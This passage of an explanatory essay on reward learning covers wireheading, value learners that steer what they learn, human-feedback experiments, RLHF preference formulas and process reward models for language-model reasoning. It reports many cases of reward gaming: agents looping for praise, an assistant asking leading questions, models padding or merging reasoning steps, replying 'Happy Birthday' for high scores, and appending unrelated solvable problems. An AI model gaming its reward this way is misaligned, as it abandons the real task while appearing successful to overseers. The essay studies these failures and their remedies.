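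In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard accepts that a learned model is only an approximation, and so is any utility computed from it. He replies in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters anyway, such as shooting yourself with a pistol you mistook for a hair dryer. That is a reason to want accurate models, but accuracy isn't enough, because a model could predict the greenhouse perfectly without having any single variable that represents "wet soil".

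Dewey's proposal is to have the agent learn the utility function. As *Value learning*, a LessWrong reference page, describes it, the agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each one that depends on its history. It chooses the plan with the highest

Σ P(h | plan) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where the inner sum runs over the pool. *Value learners & wireheading* explains the difficulty with this. The agent scores each future with the probabilities that would hold in that future, so it can gain by influencing what it learns.

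Suppose an assistant thinks its user is equally likely to want an easy task or a hard one. Doing the easy task when the user wants it has a utility of 10, doing the hard task when the user wants it has a utility of at most 2, and doing the wrong task has a utility of 0. If the assistant asks a neutral question and does what the user says, its expected utility is 6. If it asks a leading question that always gets the answer "easy", and its learning rule treats every answer as true, its expected utility is 10. A better rule would treat the answer to the leading question as uninformative. The assistant would still be only 50% sure that the user wanted the easy task, so asking the leading question would have an expected utility of 5, and the neutral question would be better.

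In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when this problem arises for some types of agents and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Everitt and colleagues discuss two other solutions. One is to treat the user's answers as evidence about a fixed goal, as the better rule does. The designer then has to specify how the user's answers relate to their wishes, including when the agent has interfered, because the agent never observes the true goal and so can't learn the relation from experience. Such an agent might also value information so much that it interrogates the user. The other solution is to pursue the goal that the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. That agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

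## What people mean when they score an agent's behaviour

An agent that learns from a person's scores has to interpret them correctly. A score of 1 for a step could be a reward, which the agent should add to later scores. It could also be a judgement of the step's long-run worth, like the expert's scores in the 4×3 grid, in which case the agent shouldn't add it to later scores.

### Praise for each good step

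*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house and stay out of the garden. In the experiments, the yard is a three-by-three grid. The dog starts in the bottom left square, the house is in the top right, and the garden fills the four squares at the bottom right, so the correct route is up, up, right, right.

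Suppose the owner gives 1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. The correct route earns 4. But Fido can also go up, up and right, then down through the garden and back to the start. Leaving the garden counts as correct, so this lap earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and he can repeat it. If Fido wants the highest total, he will never go into the house. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled near its starting point for the same reason. Abel and Ho describe a human version, in which a runner whose only intermediate goal is to beat the previous day's time does best by repeatedly slowing down and then improving.

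The owner's scores are still accurate as messages. Ho and colleagues describe a second kind of learner that uses them to infer which policy the teacher has in mind:

P(target policy | history) ∝ P(target policy) × Π P(score | state, action, target policy)

The learner starts with a probability for each possible target policy. After each score, it multiplies each policy's probability by how likely that score would be if that policy were the target. If teachers praise correct steps 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, a single "good dog" makes policies that include that step nine times as likely relative to the others. The learner uses praise only to infer the target policy, so it gains nothing by walking in circles to get more of it.

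Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people have in mind by having 39 participants watch 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible move on the grid. Participants scored each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain sequences, such as two scoldings followed by three praises, to no feedback. By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile. On a scale from −1 to 1 per step, the six-step lap through the garden earned a total of 1.20 on average.

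People might think of a shock as an incentive and a scolding as a message, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people and two separate scales. One had only physical feedback, such as a tap or a biscuit, and the other had only words. The results were almost the same. 36 of 40 people produced loops on the physical scale, and 35 of 40 did on the verbal scale.

The scores in the original experiment followed two main patterns. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Sixteen scored the square the dog landed on, so they praised any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. The second pattern doesn't suit a learner that treats scores as messages about steps either, because forward and backward steps along the path both earn praise. Ho and colleagues suggest that these sixteen people may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the whole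 route.

Owners normally give fewer treats as a dog improves, which could remove the loops. In a second set of experiments, people trained one dog that improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of their feedback. After two perfect days, the lap through the garden still earned 0.67. After seven, it earned 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, although people still praised the intermediate steps. So people may stop rewarding the loop once a dog learns the route, but a dog that maximised its total reward might never learn it. In a third set, people trained live learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets that people have a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate.

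### Learning with no regard for future scores

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a system for training agents with human scores, in 2009. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes its three parts. Because people take time to react, TAMER spreads each score over the agent's last few steps. It then fits a model that predicts the score for any action in any state, and chooses the action with the highest predicted score.

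TAMER calls the scores rewards but uses them as action values, since it never adds one to the next, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Other researchers had also chosen low discount factors for human scores, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers rarely go below 0.9 for programmed rewards. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a score one second away counted for only 0.13 of its value.

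Knox and Stone explain this pattern by people's tendency to praise. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise. When most scores are positive, some loop probably has a positive total, and reaching the goal ends the praise. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits", as they had in an earlier conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

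They tested this explanation by training new agents on models of 19 trainers' scores in the car task, using different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents trained at γ = 1 never reached the top of the hill, even though they collected more predicted praise than those trained at γ = 0.

But the 19 people had been training an agent with γ = 0, and might have scored a more far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train an agent live in a small maze, with a discount factor chosen at random from five values between 0 and 1. Performance again fell as γ rose, and 86.6% of the trainers created a loop with a positive total reward. Trainers adapted somewhat. At γ = 0.99 and above, most punished more than they praised, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to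 work.

A trainer has to teach every step to an agent that ignores the future. If something blocks the usual route, the agent hasn't learned where the goal is. Knox and Stone found that they could use a high γ if they moved the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and let it continue to collect scores, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise. Agents generally did well at any γ below 1, and there was some evidence that far-sighted agents learned where the goal was and not just how to get there. But these agents could recalculate nearly optimal plans as they went. When Knox and Stone used agents that mainly updated their estimates for nearby squares, as many practical algorithms do, the excess of praise caused problems again.

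### Scores that depend on the learner

TAMER assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same score whatever the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. "Bad" dogs walked straight across the green squares, "alright" dogs took a safe but slow route, and "good" dogs took the shortest safe route. Each person watched a dog behave in one of these ways twice. On the third run, every dog took the "alright" route. People scored its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

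| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised a dog for the step if it had been doing worse, but punished the other dogs for taking the same step in the same state. A reward that depends only on the state and action can't produce this pattern. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage can, because it measures an action against the agent's usual behaviour. If three actions have long-run values of 0, 5 and 10, the advantage of the middle action is 5 for an agent that usually takes the worst action, 0 for one that usually takes the middle action, and −5 for one that usually takes the best.

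The data fit this account only roughly. The "alright" dog had the lowest average score, although it did not differ significantly from the "good" dog's. If people scored by advantage alone, the "good" dog would get the lowest score, and the "alright" dog would get about 0 for doing what it always did. People may also compare the step with the best route, and by that standard it is a mistake for any dog.

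MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, on the idea that feedback resembles advantage. Many learning algorithms estimate the advantage of each action they take, then make the action more likely if the estimate is positive and less likely if negative. COACH uses the trainer's score instead of the estimate. A score of zero changes nothing, so trainers can stop praising a behaviour once the agent has learned it. With TAMER, tapering off praise can make the agent unlearn the behaviour, as happened in one of the researchers' robot examples. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, reports that a similar approach worked for agents that take raw pixels as input.

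A loop can still have a positive total when advantages are measured against a poor policy, because many ordinary steps improve on that policy. No advantage measured against the best policy is above zero, so on that scale no loop can have a positive total. People who hand out treats aren't using that scale, since a treat is a positive score. But if they only say which of two pieces of behaviour is better, it doesn't matter where zero falls on their scale.

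### Comparing two clips

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. A program then fits a reward model, a function that assigns a score to each step so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. To do this, it needs a formula for how people choose. The usual one is

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(Σr₁ − Σr₂)

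Here Σr₁ and Σr₂ are the sums of the rewards in the two clips, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.5 when x = 0 and approaches 1 as x grows. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose using regret instead:

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

A clip's regret is the value that the agent loses through its mistakes in that clip. It is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where the asterisk means that the agent behaves optimally afterwards. In other words, it is minus the sum of the optimal advantages. If nothing in the environment is random, the formula simplifies to

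regret = V*(start) − [Σr + V*(end)]

Suppose an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, without discounting. Two clips begin five steps from the goal and last for two steps:

| | Walks towards the goal | Walks away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the start state | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the end state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

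The summed-reward formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip. The regret formula predicts that 98% choose the first, which seems much closer to what people would do. The formulas can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it ends before the crash.

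Luck is another source of disagreement. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. People who always choose the clip with the higher reward rank a win first, the safe action second and a loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not whether to gamble. People who judge by regret prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if the clip shows it losing, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the other clip shows the gamble winning. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies.

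The two formulas agree when nothing is random and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The values of the start states then cancel and the end states have zero value, so the comparison depends only on the sums of rewards.

To see which formula fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. After removing people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured each formula's fit by its average loss, where lower is better:

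| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| Every choice is 50–50 | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people made. Regret fits better but leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. In pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

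The practical difference was largest when data were scarce. With batches of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, reward functions fitted with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the summed-reward formula. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward formula's performance. Without those comparisons, that formula led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

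This is good evidence against the summed-reward formula, but it comes from one small game whose rewards people had learned in advance. The regret formula assumes that people recognise good decisions. The game was designed to make the best route hard to work out from most squares, and the regret formula still did better. That formula may do worse when raters lack expertise, such as when they judge a long computer program.

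### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but a program assumes they judge by summed reward, the program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and labels it "reward". *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that the regret and summed-reward formulas both compare sums over the steps of each clip. The regret formula sums the optimal advantage and the other sums the reward, but the fitting procedure is the same.

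If the approximation were exact, the mislabelling would be almost harmless. The best action in each state would score 0 and no action would score higher, so an agent that maximised the total would always take the best action, whatever the discount factor. Potential-based shaping produces these same scores when the potential equals the optimal value, so the agent could also skip training and choose the highest-scoring action in each state.

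Learned scores aren't exact, and one kind of error is invisible in the data. Adding the same constant to every step's score changes the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no comparison between them can detect it. In the task with a loss of 1 per step, a step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0, and a step away has −2. This is what happens when the learned scores are too high by a constant:

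| Constant added | Step towards the goal | Step away | One step each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If the constant is above 1, an undiscounted agent that adds up the scores does best by walking back and forth forever. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state goes straight to the goal in every row.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks, using simulated comparisons based on regret. In 75 runs, an agent that added up the learned scores performed differently from one that chose the action with the highest score. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted which would do better from whether any loop had a positive total score. When a loop has a positive total, an agent that adds up scores avoids finishing, which is harmful if it should finish but useful if the task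 is best continued forever. If every loop has a negative total, that agent tries to finish even when it shouldn't.

One remedy is to let some clips continue after the task has ended and score each extra step 0, which gives the program a fixed point for measuring the other scores. This remedy moved the highest score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way, so some arbitrary bias towards or against finishing remained. Designers could instead subtract each state's highest score from all the scores in that state. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if people had in fact been judging by summed reward.

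### One score for a whole answer

Chatbot developers have mostly avoided this problem by scoring whole answers. Usually, people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each answer counts as one action, and the task then ends. With only one step, the return and the action value are both the same as the reward.

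The two formulas for people's choices also become equivalent. Suppose two answers have rewards of 7 and 5, and the best possible answer has a reward of 9. Their regrets are 2 and 4. The difference is 2 whether we compare rewards or regrets, so both formulas predict that people choose the first answer 88% of the time. It therefore doesn't matter whether the raters were thinking of immediate or long-run worth.

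A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a training program may treat each token as a step. The problem doesn't return as long as only the last token earns a reward, because the undiscounted return is then still the score of the whole answer, and the user doesn't intervene between tokens. If each step of a chatbot's reasoning gets its own score, however, the program has to combine those scores.

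The gap also reopens when a conversation has several turns. Suppose a user asks a vague question. The chatbot can guess at an answer, or it can ask what the user means and give a better answer on the next turn. What a developer should do with the raters' scores depends on what the raters meant by them:

- Raters who consider where a reply leads might give the guess 6, the clarifying question 8 and the answer that follows it 9. Choosing the highest-rated reply on each turn works well. Adding up the scores doesn't, because a needless second question that earns only 4 raises the total from 17 to 21.
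- Raters who consider only how useful a reply is at that moment might give the guess 6, the question 0 and the later answer 9. A chatbot that chooses the highest-rated reply will always guess. It needs to look ahead to learn that asking first leads to a total of 9.

According to Knox and colleagues, the developers of ChatGPT and several similar systems trained on each reply as if it were a separate task, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. If the scores are rewards, this choice is hard to justify because it ignores the rest of the conversation. It is correct if the scores are advantages, and the developers can then keep their code and change only how they interpret it.

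That interpretation is less useful to developers who want a chatbot to learn from how whole conversations turn out. They need a reward they can add up over turns, and comparisons of single replies don't provide one under the summed-reward formula. With such comparisons, the formula produces the same reward function whatever the discount factor γ, so the choice of γ is arbitrary even though it can change which policy is best. The regret formula could in principle recover a suitable reward, but the program would have to re-estimate the optimal advantages every time it adjusted the reward during training, which is hard to do with large language models.

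### When raters disagree

A single-turn score has a separate problem if it has to represent many people. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are transitive, as the vNM axioms require, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

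*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same proportions to show why no reward model can fit such data. For the logistic formula to give a probability of 2/3, the preferred answer must score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. So A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. These differences add up to 2.08, but they would have to add up to 0 because they begin and end with the same answer. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50–50 split in every comparison.

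Whether such a circle affects a reward model depends on which answers the model can distinguish. Reward models turn each answer into a list of numbers that describe its features, then compute a score from that list. If the features are too coarse to distinguish A from C, the model has to give them the same score and loses information about people's preferences between them. Finer features avoid that loss but can expose more circles. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's error, beyond what is unavoidable, is exactly the sum of the error from coarse features and the error from circles. They extend the result to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

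The researchers measured both parts on simulated data and on people's preferences about jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the first part shrank and the second grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This last finding is weaker evidence against detailed features than it looks, because a model with more features can always reproduce the scores of a model with fewer, so its best achievable fit shouldn't be worse. The higher totals probably come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. More features can't remove the circles, however, because they come from combining the preferences of people who want different things.

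## Adding up scores for the steps of a language model's reasoning

A single score for a whole answer gives little guidance when the answer is a long piece of reasoning. If a language model makes a mistake in the twelfth line of a proof, a score of 0 doesn't show which line was wrong. Many developers therefore use a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution, though these scores are often values rather than rewards.

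### From ranking answers to training

Developers first used process reward models to choose among finished answers. A language model writes many solutions to the same problem, the process reward model scores every step, and the developer keeps the solution whose worst step has the highest score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a close approximation of this rule on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 1,024 solutions per problem. Accuracy was 42.4% for a single solution, 57.4% for the most common answer, and 62.6% for the answer with the best step scores.

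Using the same scores as rewards in training is riskier than using them to rank existing solutions. Training changes the language model in whatever way raises its total, so the model can come to produce kinds of solutions that the scorer misjudges. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

### What a step's score means

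One way to build a scorer is to have people mark each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used set of such labels needed 800,000 labels to cover 12,000 problems. A cheaper way is to stop after a given step, have a language model finish the solution several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75.

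The second method estimates the chance of eventual success, which is how *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's score. This chance is the value of the partial solution if a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no discounting. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "process reward model" for models that score correctness, but notes that other researchers use it for models that behave like value functions.

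Adding up either type of score causes problems. A sum of values counts the same expected future reward again at each step, as with the expert's scores in the 4×3 grid. Correctness scores don't have that problem, but if every correct step earns a positive score, a solution with more steps still earns more.

Suppose one solution has five steps scored 0.9 each, another has twenty steps scored 0.6 each, and the question alone, before any step, scores 0.5:

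| How the scores combine | Five steps at 0.9 | Twenty steps at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 12 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sum of changes in score | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The worse solution gets the higher sum because it is longer. A discount factor of 0.9 narrows the gap, but the long solution still scores 5.3 against 3.7 for the short one. Adding a bonus of 5 for a right answer isn't enough either, since the short solution would score 9.5 if it was right and the long one would score 12 even if it was wrong.

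If the reward for each step is the change in score, a step that leaves the score unchanged earns nothing, and the rewards add up to the last score minus the first. This is potential-based shaping with the score as the potential. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes process reward models in general as an application of such shaping and concludes that they leave the best policy unchanged. That conclusion holds when the rewards are changes in score, provided that the finished solution has a potential of 0, but not when the rewards are the scores themselves.

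### Padding in practice

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of padding in a small language model trained on mathematics problems. The model received a reward for a right answer plus the sum of its step scores, and it learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one solution, the first steps were headings such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9, and the last were single words or an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total was 146.42, and since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had well over a hundred steps.

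The scorer was reasonably accurate here. It gave the emoji a low score, and a harmless heading does leave the chance of success high. But when the scores are added up, any step with a positive score raises the total.

The researchers tried two fixes, called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step scored 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.2 gets −0.6, so extra steps can't raise the total. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step, except that the last step gets no process reward and the one before it keeps its full score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 before the last one, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The rewards from any of these steps onwards then add up to that step's own score, which is the right total when the score already accounts for later steps.

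| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers plus both | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell sharply later on. The repairs prevented this drop, but even together they improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. Simpler repairs were less reliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, a fixed penalty per step could still leave the padded version with a higher score than the original.

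### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues argue that training should use the same rule as ranking, in which a solution is only as good as its worst step. Under their rule, the return from a step is the lowest score still to come, or 0 if the worst step has already passed. They implement it by reweighting the scores, so that the rest of the training program can go on adding:

new reward for step i = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/T)

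Here rᵢ is the score of step i, the sum runs over all steps, and T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. With T = 0.1, the value used in the paper, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 become rewards of about 0.04, 0.51 and 0.09. These add up to 0.64, close to the minimum score of 0.6. The rewards for twenty steps that each score 0.6 also add up to 0.6.

Their scorer learned from human judgements of correctness, so it didn't estimate the chance of success, but ordinary summation still failed. For example, in one nine-step answer, the first three steps describe how to approach the problem and the other six carry out the work, with mistakes. Summation made the first three steps more likely and the mistaken ones less likely, so the model learned to describe an approach without solving anything. Training collapsed at update 25.

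These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30% at update 80 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum, plus right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The 49.3% seems to be an error, because the five scores listed for that model average 48.3%, the same as when training used only right answers. That is still a good result for a method that used no right answers, and on one benchmark it reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training time. Nearly all of the further gain to 53.3% comes from the AMC23 benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%.

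Taking the minimum works better when the scores measure correctness than when they estimate the chance of success. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that once a solution contains an error, every continuation of it contains that error too, so one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect. The chance of success, however, can rise again after it falls. If a model tries a dead end, notices, and finds the right method, its scores might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and taking the minimum would give the solution a low score of 0.2. *PRPO* (2026) also objects that this rule discards most of the information in the other scores, especially the high ones.

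### Inflating and merging steps

An average can't grow without limit, but a model can still raise it by changing how it divides up its work. Rahman and colleagues trained a scorer that gives a verdict of correct or incorrect on each step and then on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

0.4 × (share of steps that are correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the final verdict is "correct", otherwise 0)

If four of a solution's five steps are correct, its share of correct steps is 0.8. If the model adds fifteen trivial, correct steps, the share rises to 0.95, although the mistake is still there. In training, models broke simple arithmetic into more and more steps. A problem that took 19 steps at update 80 took 39 at update 270.

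Another reward had the opposite effect and led the model to put its entire solution into one step. It gave each step 1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. Ten correct steps earned 0.1 each and a single correct step earned 1, so the totals were equal. But the method then compared each step's reward with those of all steps in all solutions to the same problem, which strongly favoured a step that earned 1 over one that earned 0.1. Cheng and colleagues saw similar merging of steps when they subtracted an average step score once for every step, which lowered the totals of longer solutions more.

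The reward with the best results across six benchmarks used only the scorer's final verdict, which it gave after explaining its judgement of each step. Models trained this way averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for models trained on known right answers. Its verdicts on individual steps helped the scorer judge the solution but were not added up, so the model could not increase its reward by changing the number of steps.

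### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should measure how much the step changes the chance of success, which is called the step's advantage. The chance of success after a step also depends on the quality of the steps before it. Suppose one step lowers a solution's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.65, and another raises a different solution's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that keeps the step with the highest resulting chance would keep the first, even though that step made success less likely.

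The researchers measure progress by the success rate of a second model, which they call the prover, because the training program already computes the first model's advantages from the final results. If the prover is too strong, it can succeed from almost any point in the reasoning, and if it is too weak, it fails from almost any point, so in either case no step seems to matter.

One way to make a prover is to let the original model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If its chance on one attempt is q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises q from 0.1 to 0.2:

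| Attempts, K | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

In the search experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32. A prover can be weaker than the model being trained. When the researchers trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the smaller model was the best prover for both.

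It matters that they don't add up progress over later steps. Like a potential-based bonus, the total progress from any step to the end would favour the same steps as the final result does. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with its own progress only, in addition to the usual credit for the final result:

credit = Q(s, a) + α × (progress under the prover)

Here Q(s, a) is the model's own chance of success after the step and α is a weight. The extra term gives a useful step some credit even when the solution later fails. Compared with training on final results alone, this method raised accuracy by more than 6% and needed five to six times fewer samples. When the researchers instead rewarded steps with a strong prover's chance of success, the models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a restated problem, so every restatement gets a high score.

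### Adding step scores to the advantage

Several recent methods also credit each step directly, but take the score from a general-purpose model. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. After each attempt at a task, they ask it whether each step made progress. They then compare the answers across all steps of eight attempts at the same task:

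step credit = (probability − average probability) / standard deviation

The training program adds a multiple of this credit to the advantage computed from the final results. As in TAMER, the system that learns from human scores, an action gets no credit for the scores of later actions, so extra steps don't add to its credit.

The method is most useful early in training, when every attempt at a task may fail and the final results give no guidance. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it raised the success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.

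On WebShop, however, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored below average and its searches scored above. Training on these scores therefore made the agent search more and buy less. The researchers fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. They used only the final results to train the agent's choice between searching and buying.

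Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their credit isn't potential-based shaping and can change which behaviour the agent learns. An action that scores above average becomes more likely even if it doesn't help, so the method depends on the scorer giving useless actions low scores.

### When the scorer is wrong

To test that dependence, Fan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with a crude rule. The rule gave an action 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier action with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which all satisfy the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded in 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for an agent with no step credit and 72.1% for one with the original scorer. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.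 The rule itself caused the failure, since this method doesn't add up scores.

The minimum rule doesn't correct a scorer's mistakes either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models trained on step scores alone eventually learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads a solution from left to right, and it gave these replies high scores without accounting for the missing solution. In the main experiment this began at update 270. Supplying right answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it, because these replies are never correct.

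A single score for the whole solution can also be wrong. Before Rahman and colleagues restricted the format of answers, their models learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that they could solve. The scorer gave these answers full marks, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero.

Rewarding each step by the change in score fails if the scores drift. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a language model judged the partial work of programming agents. Its scores rose as the work got longer, but they did not get better at predicting success. If a score drifts from 0.5 to 0.8 just because the agent has written more, the changes still add up to a reward of 0.3. According to the paper, the scores are suitable for comparing attempts of the same length but not as process rewards.

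A scorer can also be right about most steps and still leave out something important. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers. One model scored each turn of the agent's work, and the final edit got a separate outcome score. The researchers compared each turn's score with the scores for the same turn in other attempts, then added the result to the advantage with a weight of 0.5. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more footage and reasoned at greater length, but often didn't finish:

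| Training signal | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the weight at 0.5 for 20 updates, lowered it to zero over the next ten, and trained on outcomes alone for the remaining 20. The agent kept much of the habit of checking the footage but usually finished the job. Most of the gain over training on outcomes alone came from the longest type of task, adding sound and transitions, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. The average on the other three types was almost the same, at 0.568 against 0.559. The researchers chose when to lower the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight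 run went wrong, so a developer with a new task would have to watch the outcome score to know when to stop relying on the step scores.

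## How errors in reward become errors in value

A scorer that scores most steps correctly can still lead an agent to neglect its task, as happened with the agent that edited film trailers. A standard result in reinforcement learning guarantees nearly optimal behaviour from a nearly correct reward, but only if the reward is nearly correct for every state and action, including those that are rare or absent in the data used to create it.

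### The guarantee

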